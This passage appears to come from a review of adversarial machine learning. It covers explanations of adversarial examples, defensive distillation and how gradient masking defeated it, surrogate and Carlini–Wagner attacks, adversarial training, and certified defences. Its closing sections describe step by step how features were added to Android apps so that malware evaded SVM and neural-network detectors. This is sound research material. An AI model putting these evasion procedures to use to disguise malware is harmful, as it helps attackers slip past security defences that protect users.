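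A Gaussian unit has low confidence far from its centre, which also makes it generalise poorly. Its confidence falls from 60.6% to 1.2% when the distance from the centre roughly triples, and harmless changes can move a digit that far as well as attacks can. Shifting a 7 a few pixels to the left can change a large share of its pixels, and the unit cannot distinguish this shift from an attack. A designer can add more centres or widen the existing units, but wider units remain confident farther from their centres. An SVM gets its many centres from the training data, while a deep network is supposed to learn features that make the shift irrelevant.

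Goodfellow and his colleagues therefore tried to build deep networks from RBF and other quadratic units. Every version that resisted the attack had a high error even on its training data. One likely reason is that a Gaussian is almost flat far from its centre, so training lacks a useful gradient there, as the attackers did in Han and Rubinstein's experiments. Goodfellow and his colleagues concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to attack.

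### Why different models make the same mistake

The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a change to the input matters more than its end point, models whose weights point in similar directions will make similar errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that neural networks all come to resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data.

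To check this, they made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to the other two models. When softmax regression and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The 84.6% agreement supports their idea. The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, so they inferred that even the RBF network behaves in a partly linear way. Random guessing among nine wrong digits would give about 11% agreement, but some of the agreement could arise because certain digits look alike.

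### Does the effect grow with the number of pixels?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the εmn argument is incomplete because the output itself may grow with n, just as the change in the output does. In the photograph example, suppose every pixel value is 0.5 and every weight is 0.01. The score is then about 753, and a change of 10.5 is only 1.4% of it. If the weights had random signs, the score would typically be about 2, and the same change would be about five times as large. The argument therefore depends on how much the weighted pixel values in an ordinary image cancel out, which n alone doesn't determine.

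They tested the point by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by about 51. A linear SVM had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels did not make the attack easier. Enlarging an image adds no detail, though, and a photograph with more detail might behave differently.

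*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) restored part of the dimension effect by showing that m is not constant. Designers usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, to keep the outputs of each layer on the same scale, so εmn grows as √n. Going from an MNIST digit to a 224 by 224 colour photograph multiplies n by 192 but the effect of the attack by only about 14. The paper proves the √n growth for most common types of network before training. In its experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after training but disappeared under strong regularisation, which may be why Tanay and Griffin's regularised SVM did not show it.

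### Robust networks are more linear, not less

If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, robust networks should be less linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels on the 0–255 scale, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 38.0%. An attack with the same limit that took 20 small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, reduced it to 0.2%. The extra steps would not have helped if the network were linear.

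After further training on adversarial examples, the network's accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. The two attacks had become almost equally effective because the loss around each image had become flatter and closer to linear.

A one-dimensional example shows how upward curvature helps the attacker. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to change the label and has a slope of 1 at the image. If the loss is a straight line, the attacker must move the image a distance of 1. If the loss curves upwards with a constant second derivative of 4, a distance of 0.5 is enough, and with a second derivative of 12, about 0.33 is enough.

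Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. At a budget of 8 levels, accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 0% to 36.3%, so low curvature is part of the cause. Adversarial training reached 43.7%.

This contradicts the slogan "too linear" but not the arithmetic behind it. A linear function is robust only if its weights are small, as εmn implies. One gradient step had, after all, removed more than half of the ordinary network's accuracy. The experiments do undermine the paper's proposed remedy of making models more nonlinear.

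### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also objected that linearity and many dimensions are not enough to produce adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none. They made two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was entirely black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine member of the other class.

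Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. The data hardly vary in some directions, so a boundary can tilt along those directions without changing how it divides the data. But the tilt brings the boundary close to every image.

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.000001 along another. The best boundary is perpendicular to the first axis, and a point one unit away must move that full unit to cross it. If the boundary tilts by 81 degrees, the same point has to move only 0.16 units, mostly along the second axis, where the data barely vary. In Tanay and Griffin's calculation, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on a test set would barely change.

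A training method has no obvious reason to tilt the boundary this far unless it is fitting noise. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with SVMs, weak regularisation produced strong tilting, while very strong regularisation moved the boundary towards the one halfway between the class averages. The linear models in the 2013 paper fit this pattern, since those with stronger weight penalties needed larger changes to fool them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. However, the mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin stress how different the attacks on deep networks look. On MNIST, the change that fools a linear model is visible and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the change that fools GoogLeNet on photographs looks like fine-grained noise.

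### Predictive but fragile features

Attributing tilting to overfitting implies that the harmful directions are useless for classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many of them are useful. They define a feature as any function of the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use fragile patterns that people cannot see just as readily as it uses ears or tails.

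In their main experiment, they trained networks on images that all seem to have the wrong label. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and gave it that class as its label. For example, a picture of a dog might be changed invisibly so that the network classified it as a cat, and then be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pairs alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

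| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most informative because, if every dog image was labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would call real dogs cats and score below chance. The network scored 43.7%, so the changes to the images must have carried information that helps a classifier recognize real cats.

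In a companion experiment, they made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on those images in the ordinary way was somewhat robust. Robustness therefore depends on the data as well as the training method, though producing this data required a network that was already robust.

Transfer follows from this account, because separately trained networks will find many of the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the data with fixed new labels. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the types that learned more from this data.

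They allow for other causes, and cite a researcher who had built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs". These examples exploit blind spots in one set of weights instead of a pattern in the data, so the feature account explains only some adversarial examples.

### High-dimensional geometry

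Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions itself. If data are spread evenly over many dimensions, even a small region of errors lies close to almost every point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that images are not spread evenly, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

The newest version of the idea concerns the network's classes instead of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the region of image space that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the samples spread out in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, while real photographs of one class spread out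 in between 10 and 20. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the figure was more than 130,000 of 150,528.

Points tend to lie close to a region that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random point to a region with d of D dimensions is at least (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this lower bound is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions that lay farther from random images. The most robust network's regions still had about 250 dimensions.

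The correlation is clear, but it doesn't establish the cause. The sampling starts from noise, which already varies equally in all directions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, and the estimated dimension will be near 3,072 for that reason alone. High dimension may therefore be partly another measure of vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues measured the correlation across networks that others had already trained. A more direct test would be to train networks to have smaller regions, without using adversarial examples, and see whether they resist attacks.

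### Superposition

The superposition account attributes vulnerability to adversarial examples to the network's internal representation, where features have to overlap. Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units by changing how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition increased, but warns that the formula for the attack does not by itself prove that superposition is the cause.

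The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into separate features, to the image network ResNet18. A multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with the attack working by activating many overlapping features at once.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap between classes in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer just before the final classifier. They used the overlap in that layer to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the prediction correlated with the actual attacks at 0.89. With ten dimensions, enough for each class to have its own, the correlation fell to 0.16. The same overlap can arise without a narrow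 layer. In transformers trained without one, a stronger penalty on large weights cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts explain different things. The linear argument describes how small changes add up, which has to happen somewhere in almost any attack with a small l∞ budget. Tilting, fragile features and superposition are possible reasons why the weights point in directions an attacker can use. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a refinement of the linear account, in which overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

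Tilting and fragile features are also compatible if tilting does not come only from overfitting. A direction in which images hardly vary can still carry information about their class, so a boundary that tilts towards it gains some accuracy and loses robustness. Tanay and Griffin's classification of adversarial examples already allows for this case. The networks trained on apparently mislabelled images show that such information exists. Adversarial bugs would be the cases where tilting does not improve accuracy.

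The sharpest remaining disagreement is over whether fragility comes from the data or from the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is fragile because of how it depends on the pixels, so any network that uses it has the same weakness. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it shares a direction with other features. A large image network with its superposition removed would help decide between these views, but Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to make one.

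## Defensive distillation and the attacks that broke it

Researchers began trying to defend against adversarial examples before they agreed on how to explain them. One of the most prominent early defences, defensive distillation, came from computer security. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The attackers they described were much like those of the spam-filter years, and might disguise malware, alter the digits on a cheque or hide a pattern of fraudulent payments, but the target was now a deep network. The researchers wanted a defence that would barely affect the network's architecture, accuracy or speed.

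### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a classifying network usually turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation uses a version of softmax with a temperature T:

Fᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ e^(zₗ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Logits of 10, 6 and 0 give probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and almost zero at T = 1, but 41%, 34% and 25% at T = 20.

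The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

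Other researchers had invented distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and his colleagues trained a second network of the same size as the first because they wanted it to be smoother. They reasoned that soft labels would carry information about which classes resemble each other and would discourage overconfident predictions. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected this effect to persist in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis. They also noted that perfect training would make the two networks' outputs identical, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training.

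They tested the defence with their own attack, which uses derivatives to choose a few input values and changes each by a large amount. The attack could change up to 112 values per image. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network choose each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

| Attack success | No distillation | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89% | 1.34% | 0.45% |
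| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 18.23% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature.

### Why the gradients vanished

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that an attacker would use. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, but for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so these gradients were close to being rounded to zero.

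Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the cause in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. At test time, the softmax no longer divides them by 100. In Carlini and Wagner's networks, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

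If the correct class in a two-class network leads by 5 logits, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. If the lead grows to 500, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the computer stores as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the decision boundary stays the same. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker can't find them in the usual way, by following the gradient. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment had seemed robust for much the same reason.

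### Going around the defence with a surrogate

The name for this condition, gradient masking, comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Four of the people behind defensive distillation worked on that paper, together with Goodfellow. Their black-box attacker sees only the labels that a classifier returns. To get gradients, the attacker trains a surrogate:

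1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target for their labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
4. Make a new input from each old one x by adding λ sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the surrogate's output for the label y that the target gave x, and λ is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then attack the surrogate and send the results to the target.

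Step 4 moves each input in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, where a new label is likely to be informative. When the researchers used random noise as queries instead, the surrogate failed to learn. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

They tested the attack on three commercial services that train classifiers for their customers, using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 on the surrogate. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits when the surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The attack worked even though these surrogates classified only 81% and 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. With a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, the team raised the error rate to 96.19% on Amazon's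 service and 88.94% on Google's.

These numbers are weaker evidence about commercial image recognition than they seem. The researchers had uploaded MNIST and had each service train a digit classifier on it, and Amazon's was logistic regression, not a deep network. An ε of 0.3 is also a large change. Changing all 784 pixels by that amount gives an l2 length of 8.4, about five times the typical distortion in the 2013 MNIST experiments. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) instead attacked Google Cloud Vision, a finished product that Google had trained on its own data.

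None of the three services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained distilled MNIST networks themselves. The fast gradient sign method failed with a distilled network's own gradients but succeeded at every temperature they tried with gradients from a surrogate, because the surrogate had ordinary gradients and a similar decision boundary. They found milder gradient masking in a network trained on one-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.15. Attacks on that network with ε = 0.3 caused errors on 10% of the images when computed from its own gradients and on 39% when computed from a surrogate's.

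Researchers had already used surrogates to attack PDF detectors in 2013 and 2014, but they had needed a collection of real files to train them. The 2016 method needed only a handful of inputs to start, because the attacker could generate the rest and let the target label them. It also took fewer queries per attack than the method of Lowd and Meek, who needed thousands of test messages to disguise a single email, because a trained surrogate can produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples also transferred between different kinds of model, including deep networks, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

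### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A surrogate avoids the masked gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked the distilled network directly, by computing gradients from the logits before softmax could flatten them. To make the network assign the wrong label t to an image x, their l2 attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. Suppose κ is 0, the correct class has a logit of 500 and class t has 100. Then f is 400, and it falls steadily as the attacker closes the gap, reaching zero when class t draws level. Distillation makes this slope steeper, if anything, because it enlarges the logits.

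As in the L-BFGS attack, c balances the two terms, but here it multiplies the misclassification term instead of the distance. If c is too large, the distance term has little effect, so the attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces a misclassification.

The parameter κ controls confidence. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until class t leads every other class by 5 logits, so the attack goes past the boundary. A larger κ requires a larger change to the image but makes the altered image more likely to fool another network.

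Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this with a change of variables:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The attacker searches over w, which can take any value. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, while 3 gives 0.9975 and −3 gives 0.0025. Because every w gives a pixel within the allowed range, the attacker can use any standard optimiser without cutting off values.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and three ways of keeping pixels in range, on ordinary MNIST networks, to see which parts of the design mattered. Both versions of f that used logits always succeeded, while three of the five that used probabilities failed on many images. A loss based on probabilities is almost flat near the original image and much steeper near the boundary, so a value of c large enough to start the search can be a million times too large later. The change of variables mattered less.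 With the best f, the average l2 change was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables and 3.41 when the attacker clipped the pixels after each step.

The attack succeeded every time against networks distilled at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner also built versions for the l∞ distance and for l0, which counts the pixels that change. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

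| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation did make the attacker's task slightly harder. On CIFAR-10 the l2 change needed almost doubled to 0.60, which is still less than 3 levels per value on the 0–255 scale. The l0 figures are the most damaging to the original claim, because the 2015 attack almost always failed on MNIST even when allowed to change 112 values, while the later attack needed to change only 19 pixels on average.

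The older attacks had failed for reasons that had little to do with robustness. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it the new loss. The attack in the 2015 paper used probabilities, although an earlier version used logits. That version also failed on distilled networks, because it gave every logit equal weight, even those of classes the network had no chance of predicting. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

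In their last test, they used κ to make high-confidence adversarial examples against an ordinary network and showed that these also fooled the distilled one. A defender can run the same test without designing an attack for the new defence.

Much of this had precedents in the work on kernel methods. The 2013 evasion attack had pushed PDF files as far past the boundary as the budget allowed, for the same reason an attacker would raise κ. Against SVMs, it had also followed the raw score, which no softmax or sigmoid had flattened. Carlini and Wagner added the combination of high confidence with a search for the smallest change, and a systematic comparison of loss functions. They also showed that a published defence could fail completely against an attack designed with it in mind.

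### How common the failure was

Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at the deep learning conference ICLR 2018 that reported robustness to white-box attacks without proof. Seven relied on gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The new attacks defeated one of these partially and the other six completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

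Some defences masked their gradients by first passing the image through a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. Rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. But it changes each pixel by at most 0.05, so an attacker can apply the rounding as usual and ignore it when computing the gradient.

Other defences added randomness, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The designers of one such defence had called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible", but when Athalye and colleagues carried one out, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. A third group of defences ran such long computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, so the attacker had to approximate it or rewrite the problem in other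 variables.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, tested the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, to make the network respond less linearly. Together with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the figure for adversarial training alone. The original evaluation already contained a sign of the problem, since examples transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%. When a white-box attack does worse than a transferred one, it must be failing to find adversarial examples that exist, as happened with the one-step attack on adversarially trained networks.

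Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masked gradients. One-step attacks may do better than attacks with many steps, or random search may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Allowing larger changes to the image may not raise the success rate, and an attack that can change the image without limit may still fail on some images, even though it could replace each one with an image from another class.

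### Training against the worst case

The defence that held up best in the 2018 review was adversarial training with a stronger attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes within the budget, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. In the inner problem, the attacker searches for the worst permitted change to each image, and in the outer problem the defender searches for parameters θ that keep the resulting loss low.

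Like the 2012 poisoning attack, this is bilevel optimisation, but training is the outer problem. The defender can find a bad δ for each image, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on the altered image, without working out how the attacker would respond to the new parameters.

For the inner search, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

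x ← Π(x + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

where α is a small step and Π moves the result back inside the budget if it has left. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors had used a similar projection. The difference here was that the attack ran inside the training loop, with many steps where earlier adversarial training had used one.

No method can guarantee finding the true maximum, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, so a gradient-based search is unlikely to find a much worse δ. They conjectured that a network that withstood this attack would withstand any other attack that uses only gradients.

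Their best networks kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% on CIFAR-10 and could not break the defence. However, the networks had to be much larger than ordinary classification requires, and Athalye and colleagues note that training against l∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cautions that the strength of the attack used in training limits how robust the model can be.

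### Proving that no attack exists

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness. Finding a lower limit takes a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the network's classification. Szegedy and colleagues made an early attempt with a layer-by-layer bound, but it was far too loose to be useful.

A tighter method tracks the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The defender passes such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the method often fails to certify images that are safe,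 unless the defender trains the network to keep the ranges narrow.

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the class the network predicts most often. If that class has a probability p above one half under this noise, no change to the image with an l2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is about 0.58. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. The defender has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of error.

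### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most researchers now compare defences for image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers.

| Data set and l∞ budget | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
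|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by 29 points since 2017, when it was 46% with about the same limit on changes to the images. The best model still misclassifies a quarter of these small photographs after changes of at most 8 levels per colour value, and it makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinary network. Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The leaderboard may understate what is possible on ImageNet, where adversarial training of a very large network on web-scale data has beaten earlier records by more than 11 points.

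The top models for both data sets use *MeanSparse*, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. When a feature is close to its average, the method replaces it with the average, so that small changes to the image have less effect. This also flattens the network's response, which could mask gradients. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that an attack designed with knowledge of the method was stronger than standard projected gradient descent, but the modified network kept a clear advantage. The test used a small network on CIFAR-10, not the models that lead the rankings.

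Such checks are still necessary. A recent defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", combined predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class, which seemed to show that the network had learned what people see. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found severe gradient masking and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget.

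Even for adversarially trained networks, measured accuracy depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack and with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. For eleven of them, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 53.6%, 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under projected gradient descent.

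## Attacks on neural-network malware detectors

Researchers developed and tested most defences against adversarial examples, including defensive distillation, on images. Programs are harder to alter than images because they still have to run afterwards. The DREBIN collection of Android apps allows a rough comparison between older and newer models, because one team attacked a linear SVM on it and another attacked deep networks trained on the same features.

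### DREBIN's linear SVM

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built DREBIN, a malware detector light enough to run on a phone. It scans an app without running it and records each property as a feature, with a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent. The properties come from the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests, and from its code, which may contain web addresses or calls to sensitive functions. The dataset has 123,453 legitimate apps, 5,560 malicious ones and 545,333 features, though the average app has only 48 of them. DREBIN's SVM detected 94% of the malware, with false alarms on 1% of legitimate apps.

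Demontis, Melis and colleagues, including Biggio, Roli and two of DREBIN's designers, attacked this SVM in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). The attack goes through the features in descending order of absolute weight. It adds absent features with negative weights and, in its stronger form, also deletes features with positive weights from the code. It never deletes anything from the manifest, since that might stop the app from working.

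Demontis and colleagues retrained the SVM on 30,000 apps with the 10,000 most informative features, and set the threshold to give 1% false alarms. When the attacker knew the model, two changes reduced detection to 60%. The most frequent changes included requesting an obscure permission and declaring that the app needs a touchscreen. Both are rare in malware, and the SVM had given them large negative weights. Attackers who did not know the model did much worse. A commercial tool that scrambles an app's code without targeting the detector never reduced detection below 90%.

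To harden the SVM, Demontis and colleagues trained it as usual but kept every weight between a fixed lower and upper limit, so that no single feature could have too much influence. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the hardened one. An app with a score of 4.8 might therefore evade the ordinary SVM after two changes, but would need at least ten to evade the hardened one. In the experiments, it took 15 changes to reduce the hardened SVM's detection to 60%, 7.5 times as many as for the ordinary SVM, though they round this up to "ten times". Detection without an attack fell only slightly.

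### Deep networks on the same features

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, found no public neural-network detector that used this sort of feature, so they trained their own on DREBIN, with little tuning. The network that best balanced missed malware against false alarms had two hidden layers of 200 units each. Three versions of it, trained with different proportions of malware, missed 6.4% to 9.7% of the malware and gave false alarms on 1.3% to 4.0% of legitimate apps. The original SVM had missed 6.1% with 1% false alarms. None of the networks matched it on both measures, although Grosse and colleagues describe them as comparable to the state of the art.

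They adapted the attack that Papernot's group had designed for images, which changes a few inputs by a large amount:

1. Compute how fast the network's "legitimate" output rises with each feature.
2. Among the absent features that the attacker may add, set the one with the largest positive derivative to 1.
3. Repeat until the network accepts the app, no addition looks helpful, or the attack has added 20 features.

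An image attack can change a pixel slightly and recompute the gradient, but a DREBIN feature can only change from 0 to 1, where the gradient may be quite different. An l∞ budget is useless because every change has size 1, so Grosse and colleagues used the l1 distance, which counts the added features. They allowed additions only to the manifest, where each added feature takes one line and does not interfere with the code.

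The attack succeeded on 63% to 69% of the malware that the three networks had detected, with 13 to 15 added features on average. Across all 35 networks they attacked, success ranged from 35% to 84%. (Their text gives a minimum of 50%, but their own table has three lower figures.)

| | Ordinary SVM | Hardened SVM | 200-200 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected before the attack | about 94% | slightly less | 90–94% |
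| False alarms | 1% | 1% | 1.3–4.0% |
| Features changed | 2 | 15 | up to 20 |
| Detected malware that then evades | about a third | about a third | 63–69% |
| Malware still detected | 60% | 60% | 29–33% |

These two studies can't show whether the deep networks or the SVMs were more robust, because neither study ran the same attack on both. They give no sign, however, that depth made detectors easier to evade. In the reported results, the networks were harder to evade than the ordinary SVM and easier than the hardened one, but attackers could change features in the code only when attacking the SVMs. This restriction probably mattered, because when Grosse and colleagues trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack's success rose to as much as 99%. It would not have protected the SVM completely, though, because three of the five features that attackers most often added against it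 were also in the manifest.

Defences borrowed from image recognition worked less well on malware. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate to 38.5% at best, compared with about 5% on images, and the distilled networks missed much more malware. This may overstate the benefit, because Grosse and colleagues did not try an attack designed to get around masked gradients. Retraining one network with 100 adversarial examples lowered the success rate from 73% to 67%, but adding more raised it to 79%. Removing features to leave the attacker fewer options usually made the attack more successful, because each remaining feature then had more influence, whereas capping the weights in the hardened SVM had limited each feature's influence.

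### Networks that read raw bytes

DREBIN's networks still relied on features that people had designed. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) instead trained a network to learn its own features from the raw bytes of Windows programs. Their network, MalConv, reads up to the first 2 MB of a file. It replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, called an embedding, and applies 128 filters to successive windows of 500 bytes. It keeps each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the file and uses these responses to compute the probability that the program is malicious. Batch normalisation, a standard aid in training image networks, seemed to hinder MalConv's learning.

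Image attacks are poorly suited to networks that read raw bytes, because byte values are categories, not amounts. A pixel of value 117 is slightly brighter than one of value 116. But on Intel processors, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so changing the byte by one reverses the program's decision. As *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points out, raw bytes have no defined distance between them, so the usual limit on perturbation size means little.

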